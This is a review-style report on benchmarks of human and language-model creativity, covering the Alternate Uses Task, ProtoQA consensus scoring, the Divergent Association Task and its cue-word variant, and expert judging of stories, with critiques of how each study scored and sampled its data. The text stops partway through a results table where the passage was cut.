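Domanti and colleagues' paper on semantic networks tabulates eight comparisons of people and models on divergent thinking, five of which used the Alternate Uses Task. The results conflict. In one study, 42 psychology students were more original than GPT-3, although GPT-3's ideas were more useful. In another, students working in pairs beat ten chatbots. In 2023, Jennifer Haase and Paul Hanel found that 100 people and six chatbots performed about equally well. The same year, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini reported that three chatbots beat 256 people on average, but the best people matched or beat the chatbots. In 2024, Kent Hubert and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher than 151 people on both originality and elaboration.

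Some of this is progress between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and all of these models are now old. The people also differed. Some were students, and others were paid online participants who may not have tried very hard. The scoring probably matters too, since Koivisto and Grassini used six trained judges along with semantic distance, while Hubert and colleagues relied on Ocsai for originality. GPT-4 also wrote more detailed answers, so part of its lead may have come from credit for detail.

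Koivisto and Grassini's two findings are compatible because models vary less than people do, so a model can score higher than most people without ever matching the best. In Domanti and colleagues' data, the average human rating for each chat with ChatGPT-4o was between 1.93 and 2.07, while the students' averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.44.

The same figures are a reason to be cautious about Domanti and colleagues' main result, that ChatGPT-4o is less original than more creative people and more original than less creative ones. They split the students into halves using the same ratings they then compared, so any model that scores near the human median will fall between the two halves. ChatGPT-4o also outscored the less creative half by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The comparison of each participant's three best answers is more informative. ChatGPT-4o averaged 2.25 and the more creative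 students 2.59, even though the model's best three came from more than twice as many answers.

The raters' instructions may have put the model at a disadvantage here. Raters had to consider how uncommon an idea was among all the answers, and about three-quarters of those answers came from ChatGPT-4o. The answers were also listed alphabetically, which would have put many repeats next to each other.

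### Fourteen models and their bad days

In *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models in March 2025. They asked for 100 creative uses for each object, ran the request several times, and scored the results with Ocsai. They converted the scores to percentiles among the 151 people in Hubert and colleagues' study. Every model beat the average person. GPT-4o did best, averaging the 78th percentile, and Gemini Pro did worst, averaging the 66th.

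Each model's best result was about 25 percentile points above its worst, twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages. A researcher who ran each model once could therefore easily get the ranking wrong. The results cover different objects, and some objects may suit the models better, so not all of this spread is chance variation between identical runs.

The wording of the prompt mattered almost as much. When Haase and colleagues asked for practical, feasible uses instead of creative ones, the models' average fell from the 71st percentile to the 63rd. GPT-4o dropped from first place to twelfth of 14, while Mistral's model rose from the middle of the table to first.

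Haase and colleagues report that only three of 1,061 model responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores, and conclude that people are about 36 times as likely to produce a standout idea. But 1,061 is far too few to be the number of individual uses, and the counts for each model (56 or 112) suggest that each response is a whole list. If so, the result shows that a model's average score over a very long list rarely matches a highly creative person's average, and a list could fall short even if it contained several brilliant ideas.

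Haase and colleagues also found no evidence that models had improved since 2023. On five of the objects, GPT-4 averaged 3.22 in March 2023, and the comparable figure two years later was 3.67. This sizeable rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) because there were so few observations, so the result leaves open whether models had improved.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested whether different models give similar answers. They collected one list of uses for each of ten objects from each of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They then computed an embedding for each list and measured the distance between lists from different companies' models released around the same time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest, and it declined in all 1,000 repetitions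 of the analysis, each with a different selection of models.

A model can therefore score well against people while offering much the same ideas as other models. Two lists can be alike and both be good, so the similarity doesn't support Patel and colleagues' suggestion that models are becoming less creative. The embeddings also cover whole lists, so changes in length or layout could account for some of the convergence. Comparing the individual uses would help to settle this.

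## Survey-style questions scored by how many people agree

Consensus scoring is the reverse of rarity scoring. The more people in a reference group gave an answer, the more points it earns. The American game show *Family Feud* works this way. A polling company asks 100 people a question and groups their answers, and contestants try to guess the popular ones.

*ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) turned the show into a test of common sense for language models. Asked to name something people usually do before leaving the house for work, 43 out of 100 people mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. A team that answered "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" would get 73 points.

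### From 100 answers to a score

Boratko and colleagues collected 9,762 old questions from fan websites to train models. They wrote new questions for testing, since a model might already have read the old ones with their answers. They put each of 154 new questions to 100 online workers in the United States. Two people then separately grouped each question's answers and agreed on a final grouping.

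They dropped any question whose eight largest groups held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers. This makes the scoring more reliable, but it also removes the questions that people answer in the most varied ways, and a creativity test needs those most.

The model being tested gives a ranked list of answers, and a program matches each one to a group. Boratko and colleagues compared three matching methods against matches people made by hand. Exact matching made no false matches but found only 47% of the true ones. Adding synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, raised this to 58% with almost no false matches. Comparing embeddings from the language model RoBERTa found 66%, but about a quarter of the matches were wrong. They recommended using WordNet.

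The program then assigns answers to groups so that the total is as high as possible and each group counts only once. For a list of k answers, the score is:

score = (total size of the groups matched) / (total size of the k largest groups)

A second version of the score lets the model keep answering until k of its answers have failed to match any group.

Suppose 100 people name something to do with old newspapers. Forty-one say recycle them, 22 light a fire, 14 wrap breakable things, 11 line a pet's cage, 6 clean windows and 4 make papier-mâché. The other two answers are unusable. A model gives these five:

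| Model's answer | Matching group | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recycle them | Recycling | 41 |
| Put them in the recycling bin | Recycling, already counted | 0 |
| Light a fire | Fires | 22 |
| Fold them into pots for seedlings | None | 0 |
| Pay them into a bank account | None | 0 |

The model earns 63 points. The best five answers would earn 41 + 22 + 14 + 11 + 6 = 94, so its score is 63/94, or 67%. If only its first answer counted, it would score 41/41, or 100%.

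The seedling pots are a good idea because the gardener can plant pot and seedling together and the paper rots away. They score zero, like the bank account, because none of the 100 people mentioned them. Asking more people would help only a little. If one person in 500 would think of the pots, there is an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that nobody in a group of 100 does. If one person mentioned them, they would score one point, compared with 41 for recycling.

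Consensus scoring therefore measures typicality, and like rarity scoring it cannot tell a good unusual answer from a bad one.

### ProtoQA's results and its successors

Boratko and colleagues tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with and without further training on the old *Family Feud* questions. These are the scores with WordNet matching:

| Answers allowed | GPT-2 | GPT-2, further trained | People |
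|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 36.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.6% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 30.5% | 53.5% | 77.0% |

The figures for people come from 30 extra respondents, whose answers the researchers pooled and ranked by how often they occurred. A single person would usually score lower than this pooled list. In the newspaper example, one person's first answer would earn 62% on average, while the pooled answers of 30 people would usually rank recycling first and earn 100%. The comparison with GPT-2 is still reasonable because its list also came from pooling 300 sampled answers.

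The matching method affected the models' scores much more than the people's. A third system, which looked for answers in Reddit posts, scored 3.4% on its first answer with WordNet matching and 49.1% with RoBERTa. The higher score put it ahead of the untrained GPT-2, at 38.7%. Yet when it was asked to name something around the house that people often replace, its top answers were "tune", "time", "name" and "song". RoBERTa matching, which was more lenient, probably counted nonsensical answers as correct.

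These results are now only of historical interest. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) reported ProtoQA accuracy of 67.3% for GPT-3, 84.6% for InstructGPT and 94.2% for ChatGPT. These numbers suggest that guessing popular answers soon became easy for chatbots. They don't establish when models overtook people, because the paper gave no human figure and accuracy may not be the same as a share of the best possible score.

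Later work has asked models for the right proportions as well as the right answers. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, took 101 short descriptions of everyday events, each with something left unsaid, and asked 100 people to fill in the gap. Asked why somebody boiled water, for example, most people might say to cook or make tea, but those without clean water might say to kill germs. They group the answers as ProtoQA does, then compare the people's shares with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

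D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the share of people's answers in a group, q is the model's share, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and rises as they move apart. Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to every group to avoid dividing by zero.

This measure penalizes repetition, which ProtoQA's can miss. Suppose a model is asked about old newspapers 100 times and always says "recycle them". Its one-answer ProtoQA score is 100%, but its divergence from the people's answers is 1.24 (using natural logarithms). A model can only get a divergence of 0 by varying its answers as much as people do, and the measure doesn't reward it for having better ideas than they had.

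*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses 8,714 question-answer pairs from *Family Feud* to try to make a small Llama model's answers match the share of survey respondents who gave each answer. For one question, 49 of 100 people answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

### Agreeing on an answer and agreeing on its quality

The Consensual Assessment Technique also relies on agreement, but its judges agree about how creative a work is. In consensus scoring, people agree only by giving the same answer, and nobody judges the answers. Ten gardeners shown the seedling pots might all call them an excellent idea, even though none of them had thought of it.

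Researchers can measure this second kind of agreement by asking people to rate each answer, for example from 1 (would not work) to 5 (would certainly work). This report calls such ratings graded plausibility. Scoring this way requires no stored answers, so a new idea can score well. Researchers often use popularity as a substitute for plausibility, though. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) tests whether a method ranks answers by plausibility as people do, and one of its tests uses 55 of Cheng and colleagues' questions. In that test, the human ranking is based on how many people gave each answer. This is a reasonable guide to what is usual, but it puts sensible ideas that few people had near the bottom.

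Averaging ratings also loses information. Suppose 25 people rate the idea of stuffing newspaper inside a coat for warmth. If all of them give it a 3, the average is 3 and everyone has mild doubts. If 12 give it a 1, 12 give it a 5 and one gives it a 3, the average is still 3, but almost half the group thinks it is nonsense and almost half thinks it works. Keeping all 25 ratings preserves this difference.

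Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is a common summary of the spread, where p is the share of raters choosing each point on the scale. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2.32 when the ratings are spread evenly over five points. In the split example it is 1.20. But entropy ignores the order of the scale. If the 12 ones became twos and the 12 fives became fours, the disagreement would be much milder, but the entropy would still be 1.20.

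### Combining plausibility with novelty

Rarity scoring doesn't measure whether an answer is plausible, but it can be combined with plausibility ratings. The simplest way is to give an answer its novelty score if its average plausibility rating meets a threshold, and zero otherwise. Another is to rescale plausibility to a 0–1 range and multiply it by novelty. The table applies both methods to the newspaper ideas. Novelty is one minus the share of people who gave the answer, and the plausibility ratings are invented.

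| Idea | Novelty | Average plausibility | Score, threshold 2.5 | Score, threshold 3.5 | Score, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle them | 0.59 | 4.9 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Clean windows | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Seedling pots | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Stuff a coat for warmth | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pay into a bank account | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

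All three methods separate the seedling pots from the bank account. They disagree about the coat, which ties for first place under the lower threshold, gets nothing under the higher one and comes just below recycling when the scores are multiplied. A low threshold accepts some nonsense, while a high one rejects good ideas that raters don't immediately understand, which may include the most original ones. A researcher who has kept all the ratings could use another rule, such as accepting any idea that at least a third of raters gave a 4 or 5. The coat would then pass if it had split the raters and fail if they had all given it a 3.

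*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the multiplying method in a benchmark called Whiteboard. A program scores how far a response departs from common answers, then multiplies that score by a "support gate" between 0 and 1. The gate measures appropriateness when the task is to find unusual uses for an object, and whether the response keeps to the constraints when the task is a practical problem with limited tools.

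Two people each rated all 6,640 responses. Whiteboard's imagination scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 for individual responses and 0.56 for whole models. This is good evidence that the method works on individual responses, but the method is less reliable for ranking models.

The ratings also show why a very strict gate would be a mistake. The two raters thought the prompt permitted roughly a fifth of the content that Whiteboard had classed as unsupported, so a gate that gave all such content zero would have rejected some inventions the raters accepted.

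### The Infinity-Chat ratings

Few datasets have enough ratings per answer to study disagreement properly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected one as part of Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For each of 50 requests, they took 15 responses from a range of models, picking from different clusters so that the responses would vary. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. Twenty-five people also compared each of ten pairs of responses per request, which gave another 12,500 judgments.

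The raters were 2,296 native English speakers, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada. They judged whether the response had "overall high quality for achieving the user's goal". That criterion is broader than plausibility and isn't specific to creativity, so the ratings are evidence about the general quality of open-ended responses.

People often disagreed when they compared two responses. They could call either one much better or slightly better, or say the two were similar. The entropy of their choices was mostly towards the high end, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options.

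Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating with three kinds of automatic score. The first was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, reversed so that predictable text scored higher. The second came from reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train chatbots. The third came from model judges, either GPT-4o or Prometheus, a small model built for grading. The table gives the average rank correlation for each kind, first for all 750 responses and then for those with the highest entropy.

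| Responses | 56 language models (perplexity) | 6 reward models | 4 model-judge set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| 60 most disputed | −0.030 | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| 30 most disputed | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |

Even across all the responses, the correlations are modest. On average, the predictability of the wording correlated slightly better with people's ratings than the reward models' or judges' scores did, even though both were designed to assess quality. But individual models differed widely. One reward model had a correlation of 0.462 and another only 0.084, while GPT-4o reached 0.434 when asked for an overall score.

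The correlations fall as the responses become more disputed, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are less well calibrated where people disagree. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The last row covers only 30 responses, so chance can easily move a correlation there by 0.2. The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. When they picked the responses with the largest share of raters outside the majority, the reward models did not get worse, with a correlation of 0.378 on the top 30. With a measure based on Fleiss' kappa, which allows for chance agreement, the judges' correlations stayed at about 0.3 throughout.

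The pairwise comparisons involve more data and show a clearer fall in correlation. GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.239 over all 500 pairs, but at 0.032 over the 325 most disputed. The best reward model's correlation fell from 0.404 to 0.169.

Some of this fall is unavoidable. Suppose 12 of 25 people prefer the first response, 11 prefer the second and two call them similar. Jiang and colleagues' measure of disagreement is one minus the larger side's share, with ties counting half, which gives 1 − (12 + 1)/25 = 0.48. This is close to the maximum, and it leaves almost no average preference to predict. Selecting disputed pairs therefore selects pairs with similar average preferences, and correlations usually shrink when the values being predicted are close together. Even a second group of 25 people would probably match the first group less well on these pairs.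 Comparing the automatic scores with such a group would show how much of the fall is due to the models.

The same problem affects a related test, in which Jiang and colleagues kept only responses that people had rated about equally good. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.277 when they removed the most extreme ratings. They worry that reward models score equally good responses very differently, and that training therefore pushes chatbots towards one of them. This is plausible, but a low correlation doesn't demonstrate it, because a reward model could give such responses nearly identical scores and still rank them differently from people.

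A single score also cannot represent a split vote, however good the judge is. Asking the judge how many of the 25 people would choose each rating would be more informative. Its prediction could then be compared with the real ratings, using the divergence that Cheng and colleagues use for answers. The judge would get credit for recognizing that some people will love an idea and others won't understand it.

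## The Divergent Association Task and scoring by distance in meaning

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by measuring how far apart the words' embeddings are, so nobody has to rate the answers or survey a reference group. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a test for people. It is quick and costs almost nothing to score, and researchers now often give it to language models.

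### From seven words to a score

The instructions ask for single nouns, rule out proper nouns and specialized vocabulary, and tell people not to look around the room for ideas. People have four minutes, but most finish in about a minute and a half. The program keeps the first seven valid words, so a list can contain up to three mistakes and still get a score.

Olson and colleagues used embeddings from GloVe, a method that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, in this case across billions of web pages. The score is the average distance between the words, multiplied by 100:

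score = 100 × (1/21) × Σ (1 − cos(a, b))

Here a and b are the embeddings of two words, and the sum runs over the 21 pairs that seven words can form. A list of three words has only three pairs, which makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose somebody answers "candle", "walrus" and "tax", with these invented cosines:

| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Candle, walrus | 0.10 | 0.90 |
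| Candle, tax | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Walrus, tax | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The average distance is 0.94, so the score is 94. If "lamp" replaces "walrus", its cosine is 0.55 with "candle" and 0.07 with "tax". The distances become 0.45, 0.94 and 0.93, and the score falls to 77. One related pair matters less in a full list, where cutting one of the 21 distances from 0.90 to 0.45 lowers the score by only about two points.

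Olson and colleagues give three real lists as examples:

| Score | First seven words |
|---|---|
| 50 | Arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body |
| 78 | Bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree |
| 95 | Hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin |

The middle list has a roughly average score. Its closest pair is "bag" and "shoes", with a distance of 50. People who score below 50 have often misunderstood the task and named opposites such as "day" and "night", which appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

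Scores almost never exceed 100, because unrelated words have cosines near zero. The highest possible score for seven words is 100 × (1 + 1/6), or about 117. Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum, but that would require every pair of word vectors to point in opposite directions, which is impossible with more than two words.

This method avoids two problems with the Alternate Uses Task. Everyone is scored on seven words, so a long list doesn't help, and a score doesn't depend on who else took the test.

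### How well the task works for people

The evidence that the task measures divergent thinking comes mostly from comparisons with other tests. Olson and colleagues gave it to 141 psychology students in Melbourne, who also listed uses for objects such as a brick and a paper clip. The students' scores on the task correlated at 0.34 with the flexibility of the uses they listed and at 0.32 with their originality. In a second group of 285 students, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.32. When 50 people in Montreal took the test twice, two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.73.

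The students also took a convergent test that asked them to link two words with a third, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlated with this test at 0.22 and 0.23 in the two groups. These correlations are low, but those for originality on the Alternate Uses Task were no higher, at 0.21 and 0.09.

Olson and colleagues also report correlations of 0.51 with flexibility and 0.50 with originality among the 57 students in the first group who seemed to have followed the instructions and who reported no special strategy, such as naming things they could see. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the score is less informative about people who use a strategy. This is a concern when testing models, which may use a strategy every time.

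The largest study, in which 8,572 people from 98 countries took the test online, produced the weakest result. Participants gave only one use for each of two objects, and in a subsample of about 350, the originality of those uses correlated with their test scores at 0.13. Olson and colleagues blame the shortened comparison task, which is reasonable because two answers give a very rough measure of originality. They did not compare the scores with creative achievement, leaving that for future research. Olson told Medical Xpress in *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

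### People and models compared

The largest comparison, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues' *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026), used answers from 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, GeminiPro scored about the same, and the other models scored lower. GPT-4 did best at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Its average at that setting was 85.6, higher than 72% of the people's scores.

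The most creative people still scored well above the models. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, the gap was wider for the top 25% of participants and wider again for the top 10%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a group picked for high scores will have a high average. It would be fairer to compare these people with each model's best answers.

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) describes a second large comparison, which the two published in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Dawei Wang and Difang Huang. It used the same task, with 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, reports that people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. Raising the temperature did not close the gap between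 the highest human and model scores. The Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science (2025) reports that it made the models' answers more novel but less coherent, and eventually nonsensical.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Only one of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' models beat the average person, so an average over several models could easily match the human average. The comparison also depends on the human sample. Olson and colleagues' first group had a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 6.35. If those scores followed a normal distribution, GPT-4's score of 85.6 would have beaten about 87% of that group, rather than 72%.

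Newer models score much higher. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models, and GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7 when scored with GloVe, which would put it above about 98% of Olson and colleagues' first group. The claim that the most creative people beat every model may be out of date. But the comparison favours the model, because Schapiro and colleagues' prompt left out the rule against specialized vocabulary, which Olson and colleagues had included because very specific words can inflate the score. GPT-5.4 used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers at the lowest temperature tested, and its lists also include "bacterium" and "algorithm".

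Models also repeat words across lists far more than people do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. In random samples of 1,000 words each, Shen and Uzzi's team found 577 different words from people and 181 from models.

In the extreme case, a model can score well by repeating a single list. Schapiro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for ten words 40 times. It used only 13 different words in all, yet averaged 84.0, well above the average person. A person's score on one list is some evidence of how that person would do on another, but a model's score may not be, because the model may produce only one list.

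### Random words and a greedy algorithm

A more basic objection is that a program with no creative ability can get an excellent score. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared 500 lists of random nouns from the WordNet database with lists from 15 models, collecting 500 from each model at each of up to three temperatures. No model family had a higher average score than the random lists at any temperature. They used different embeddings from Olson and colleagues, but cite a 2023 study by Honghua Chen and Nai Ding in which random nouns also generally beat GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

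The comparison is a little unfair to the models because their prompt ruled out technical terms, while the random lists could include any single common noun in WordNet, however obscure. Random words from an everyday vocabulary would be a better baseline. The newest models in the study also date from early 2025, before GPT-5.4.

Nakajima and colleagues also told the models to maximize their score on the Divergent Association Task, without explaining the test. Most model families then scored higher than with the ordinary instructions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had already learned about the test in training. But the prompt they quote omits the rule against specialized vocabulary, which may account for some of the gain.

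Schapiro and colleagues wrote a program that aims for a high score. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then keeps adding the noun with the lowest average cosine to the words it has already chosen until its answer is complete. This algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the 55 models and 78.4 for people. The first two figures are averages over three kinds of embedding, but the figure for people uses GloVe alone because Olson and colleagues had published only final scores. The algorithm's lead over the models is therefore more certain than its lead over people.

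One reply is that the algorithm can look up the distances it needs, whereas people and models have to rely on what they know about words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues make this point about models. They also found that every model scored higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words, so the models were at least following the instruction. The greedy algorithm shows that a high score doesn't require creativity, but it doesn't show how a model gets one. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model might have memorized a good list, might run something like the greedy algorithm internally, or might have a general ability to connect distant ideas. They expect only the general ability to carry over to creative work, and the scores do correlate with some creative-writing benchmarks.

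### Why random words do so well

Random nouns are a legitimate and good answer to the Divergent Association Task, which requires only unrelated words. An unusual use for a brick can fail because it doesn't work, but any valid noun is appropriate here, so the score measures only novelty.

The test can still be useful for people, because they find it hard to choose words at random. Someone who has just written "cat" tends to think of "dog". Olson and colleagues suggest that high scorers are better at reaching remote associations or at suppressing common ones. A program that picks words from a database has no associations to overcome, so its score doesn't measure either skill.

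Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their test captures originality better than appropriateness. They defend it by citing its positive correlation with the test of linking two words, where raters did judge appropriateness. People who are good at naming unrelated words therefore also tend to find suitable links. This doesn't hold for every possible test-taker, since a random word generator would do very well on the first test and very badly on the second.

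Earlier research on word associations had already distinguished novelty from appropriateness. In 2018, David Heinen and Dan Johnson studied a task in which people respond to a noun with a verb. Random answers were the most novel and least appropriate, common answers were the reverse, and creative answers fell in between. Roger Beaty and Dan Johnson found a similar pattern in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (2021), where semantic distance matched people's ratings of novelty almost perfectly but their ratings of creativity only moderately. Beyond some point, then, greater distance no longer makes an answer more creative.

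### The choice of embedding

The results also depend on which embeddings the program uses. GloVe tends to put rare words far from everything else, so a list of obscure nouns can score well even if their meanings are not very different. Nakajima and colleagues therefore switched to Sentence-BERT, which builds the meaning of a rare word from smaller pieces, and its scores depended less on how rare the words were. The two methods ranked the models similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

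Nakajima and colleagues made a broader check on their own version of the task, which adds a cue word. Three sets of embeddings (GloVe, fastText and Sentence-BERT) ranked the models similarly, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. Embeddings from BERT, an older language model, gave a ranking that did not correlate significantly with any of the others. They think this is because BERT's embeddings crowd together in a few directions, which makes the angles between them less informative. This is a good reason to avoid BERT here, but a published ranking can still depend on a technical choice that few readers would notice.

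Prompts also vary. Hou and colleagues ask for nouns "as irrelevant from each other as possible" and warn other researchers to check the wording before using their results. A score can be compared with Olson and colleagues' human scores only if it uses GloVe and the same vocabulary rules.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues' version, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, is meant to restore appropriateness as a criterion. The test-taker gives ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible but all related to a cue word. Schapiro and colleagues give an example for "rock" that includes "guitar", "geology", "cradle" and "pebble". A good answer can draw on several meanings of the cue. "Walrus" would be a poor choice, however far it is in meaning from the other words, because it is unrelated to "rock".

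The novelty score uses the same formula as before. Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), averaged over the first seven valid words

An unrelated word scores about 100, and the cue itself would score 200. Nakajima and colleagues collected one list per model for each of 539 cues at each temperature. They then tested statistically whether each model's words were closer to the cues than random nouns were. Only models that pass this test get a final score, which is their average novelty. All 15 models passed.

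This test removes purely random lists, but it is very easy to pass. With 539 lists from each model and 500 random ones, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations would be enough. The weakest model at the middle temperature, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 2.46 standard deviations above the random lists. A program that gave one word related to the cue and six random nouns would have roughly a seventh of Gemini's advantage, or 0.35 standard deviations, so it would probably pass. Its seven words would also be about as far apart as random ones, so it would score higher than a model that kept to the cue. Applying the test to each list, or even each word, would prevent this.

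The result also depends on the amount of data. Schapiro and colleagues ran the task with 50 cues, and Qwen3-14B failed at every temperature despite an average appropriateness of 131.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed with an average of 132.9, which was much more precise.

### Smaller and larger models

Nakajima and colleagues found that smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini generally had higher novelty and lower appropriateness, while larger ones such as GPT-4.5 gave words closer to the cue. No model scored highest on both measures. Part of this trade-off is geometric, since words that are all close to the cue cannot be very far from one another.

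They describe the smaller models as the most creative, but this follows from ranking models by novelty once they have passed an easy test. They also tried a measure that gives weight to both qualities, scoring each model by how far it fell on the better side of a line from the average for random nouns to the average for obvious associations. The results were mixed but slightly favored the larger models.

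Schapiro and colleagues' later results suggest that the trade-off is more general than the pattern with size:

| Model | Original task | Novelty with a cue | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 66.3 | 144.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9 | 71.5 | 138.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 68.6 | 143.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.8 | 63.2 | 147.6 |

The original task uses GloVe and the other two columns use Sentence-BERT, so the original task's novelty scores are on a different scale from the others. In both pairs, the more novel model has less appropriateness. The more novel model is the smaller one in the GPT-4o pair but the larger one in the GPT-5.4 pair.

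Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers makes their word choices more conservative. As evidence, they note that raising the temperature barely changed the novelty of answers from Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, while answers from several smaller models became more novel. They accept that this is only a correlation, because the models also differ in design and training data. Comparing the same model before and after this training would be a better test.

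Closeness to the cue is also a crude measure of appropriateness. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "fragmentation" and "separation", which are related to it mainly as opposites. An ingenious link between two words that rarely occur in similar contexts would score low, although Mednick considered such remote links especially creative.

Human judgment could show whether the measure works, but the study has very little data from people. Nakajima and colleagues collected 99 usable lists from 11 people they knew, covering 70 of the cues. All 11 lived in the Netherlands and had at least a master's degree, and none was a native speaker of English, the language of the test. For 29 cues, two people each wrote a list. The appropriateness scores of the paired lists agreed weakly (0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their novelty scores did not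 agree (−0.03). Nakajima and colleagues therefore treat their comparison with people as exploratory. The participants did not judge the models' lists, so the study has no direct evidence that people would find the higher-scoring lists more creative.

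## Stories and advertising ideas judged by experts, readers and models

Writers, ordinary readers and language models can all judge a short story or an advertising idea, but these groups often prefer different things.

### Fourteen questions about a story

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing was an early attempt to make experts' judgments of fiction more systematic. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight creative writing experts to propose measures under Torrance's four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration). This produced 14 yes-or-no questions. An expert gives a short reason for each answer, and the story's score is the number of yeses. The headings fit stories only loosely, since a finished story has no list of ideas to count for fluency. Like Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, the method relies on experts, but it gives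 them specific questions.

Ten new experts applied the 14 tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Three experts assessed each story, giving 2,016 answers (48 stories × 3 experts × 14 tests). Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's passed 30% and ChatGPT's 9%. GPT-4 was the strongest model on originality, and Claude was the strongest on the other three headings.

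The experts agreed moderately on single questions (a kappa of 0.41) and more closely on total scores (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation slightly overstates their agreement, because the gap between the professionals and the models was so wide that two experts could produce similar totals just by recognizing which stories professionals had written, even if they disagreed about everything else.

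Chakrabarty and colleagues also had three language models answer the questions, using a detailed prompt for each. The models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. All these models are now old, so the results mainly show how models performed in 2023. The test is still in use, although it suits only some kinds of writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes it as designed for expert raters and edited stories of roughly 1,000 words or more, and notes that several questions concern material that shorter stories don't contain.

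### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether experts and other readers agree. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Between them, the writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, along with examples of each author's work. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the 50.

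The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the model's excerpt.

| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
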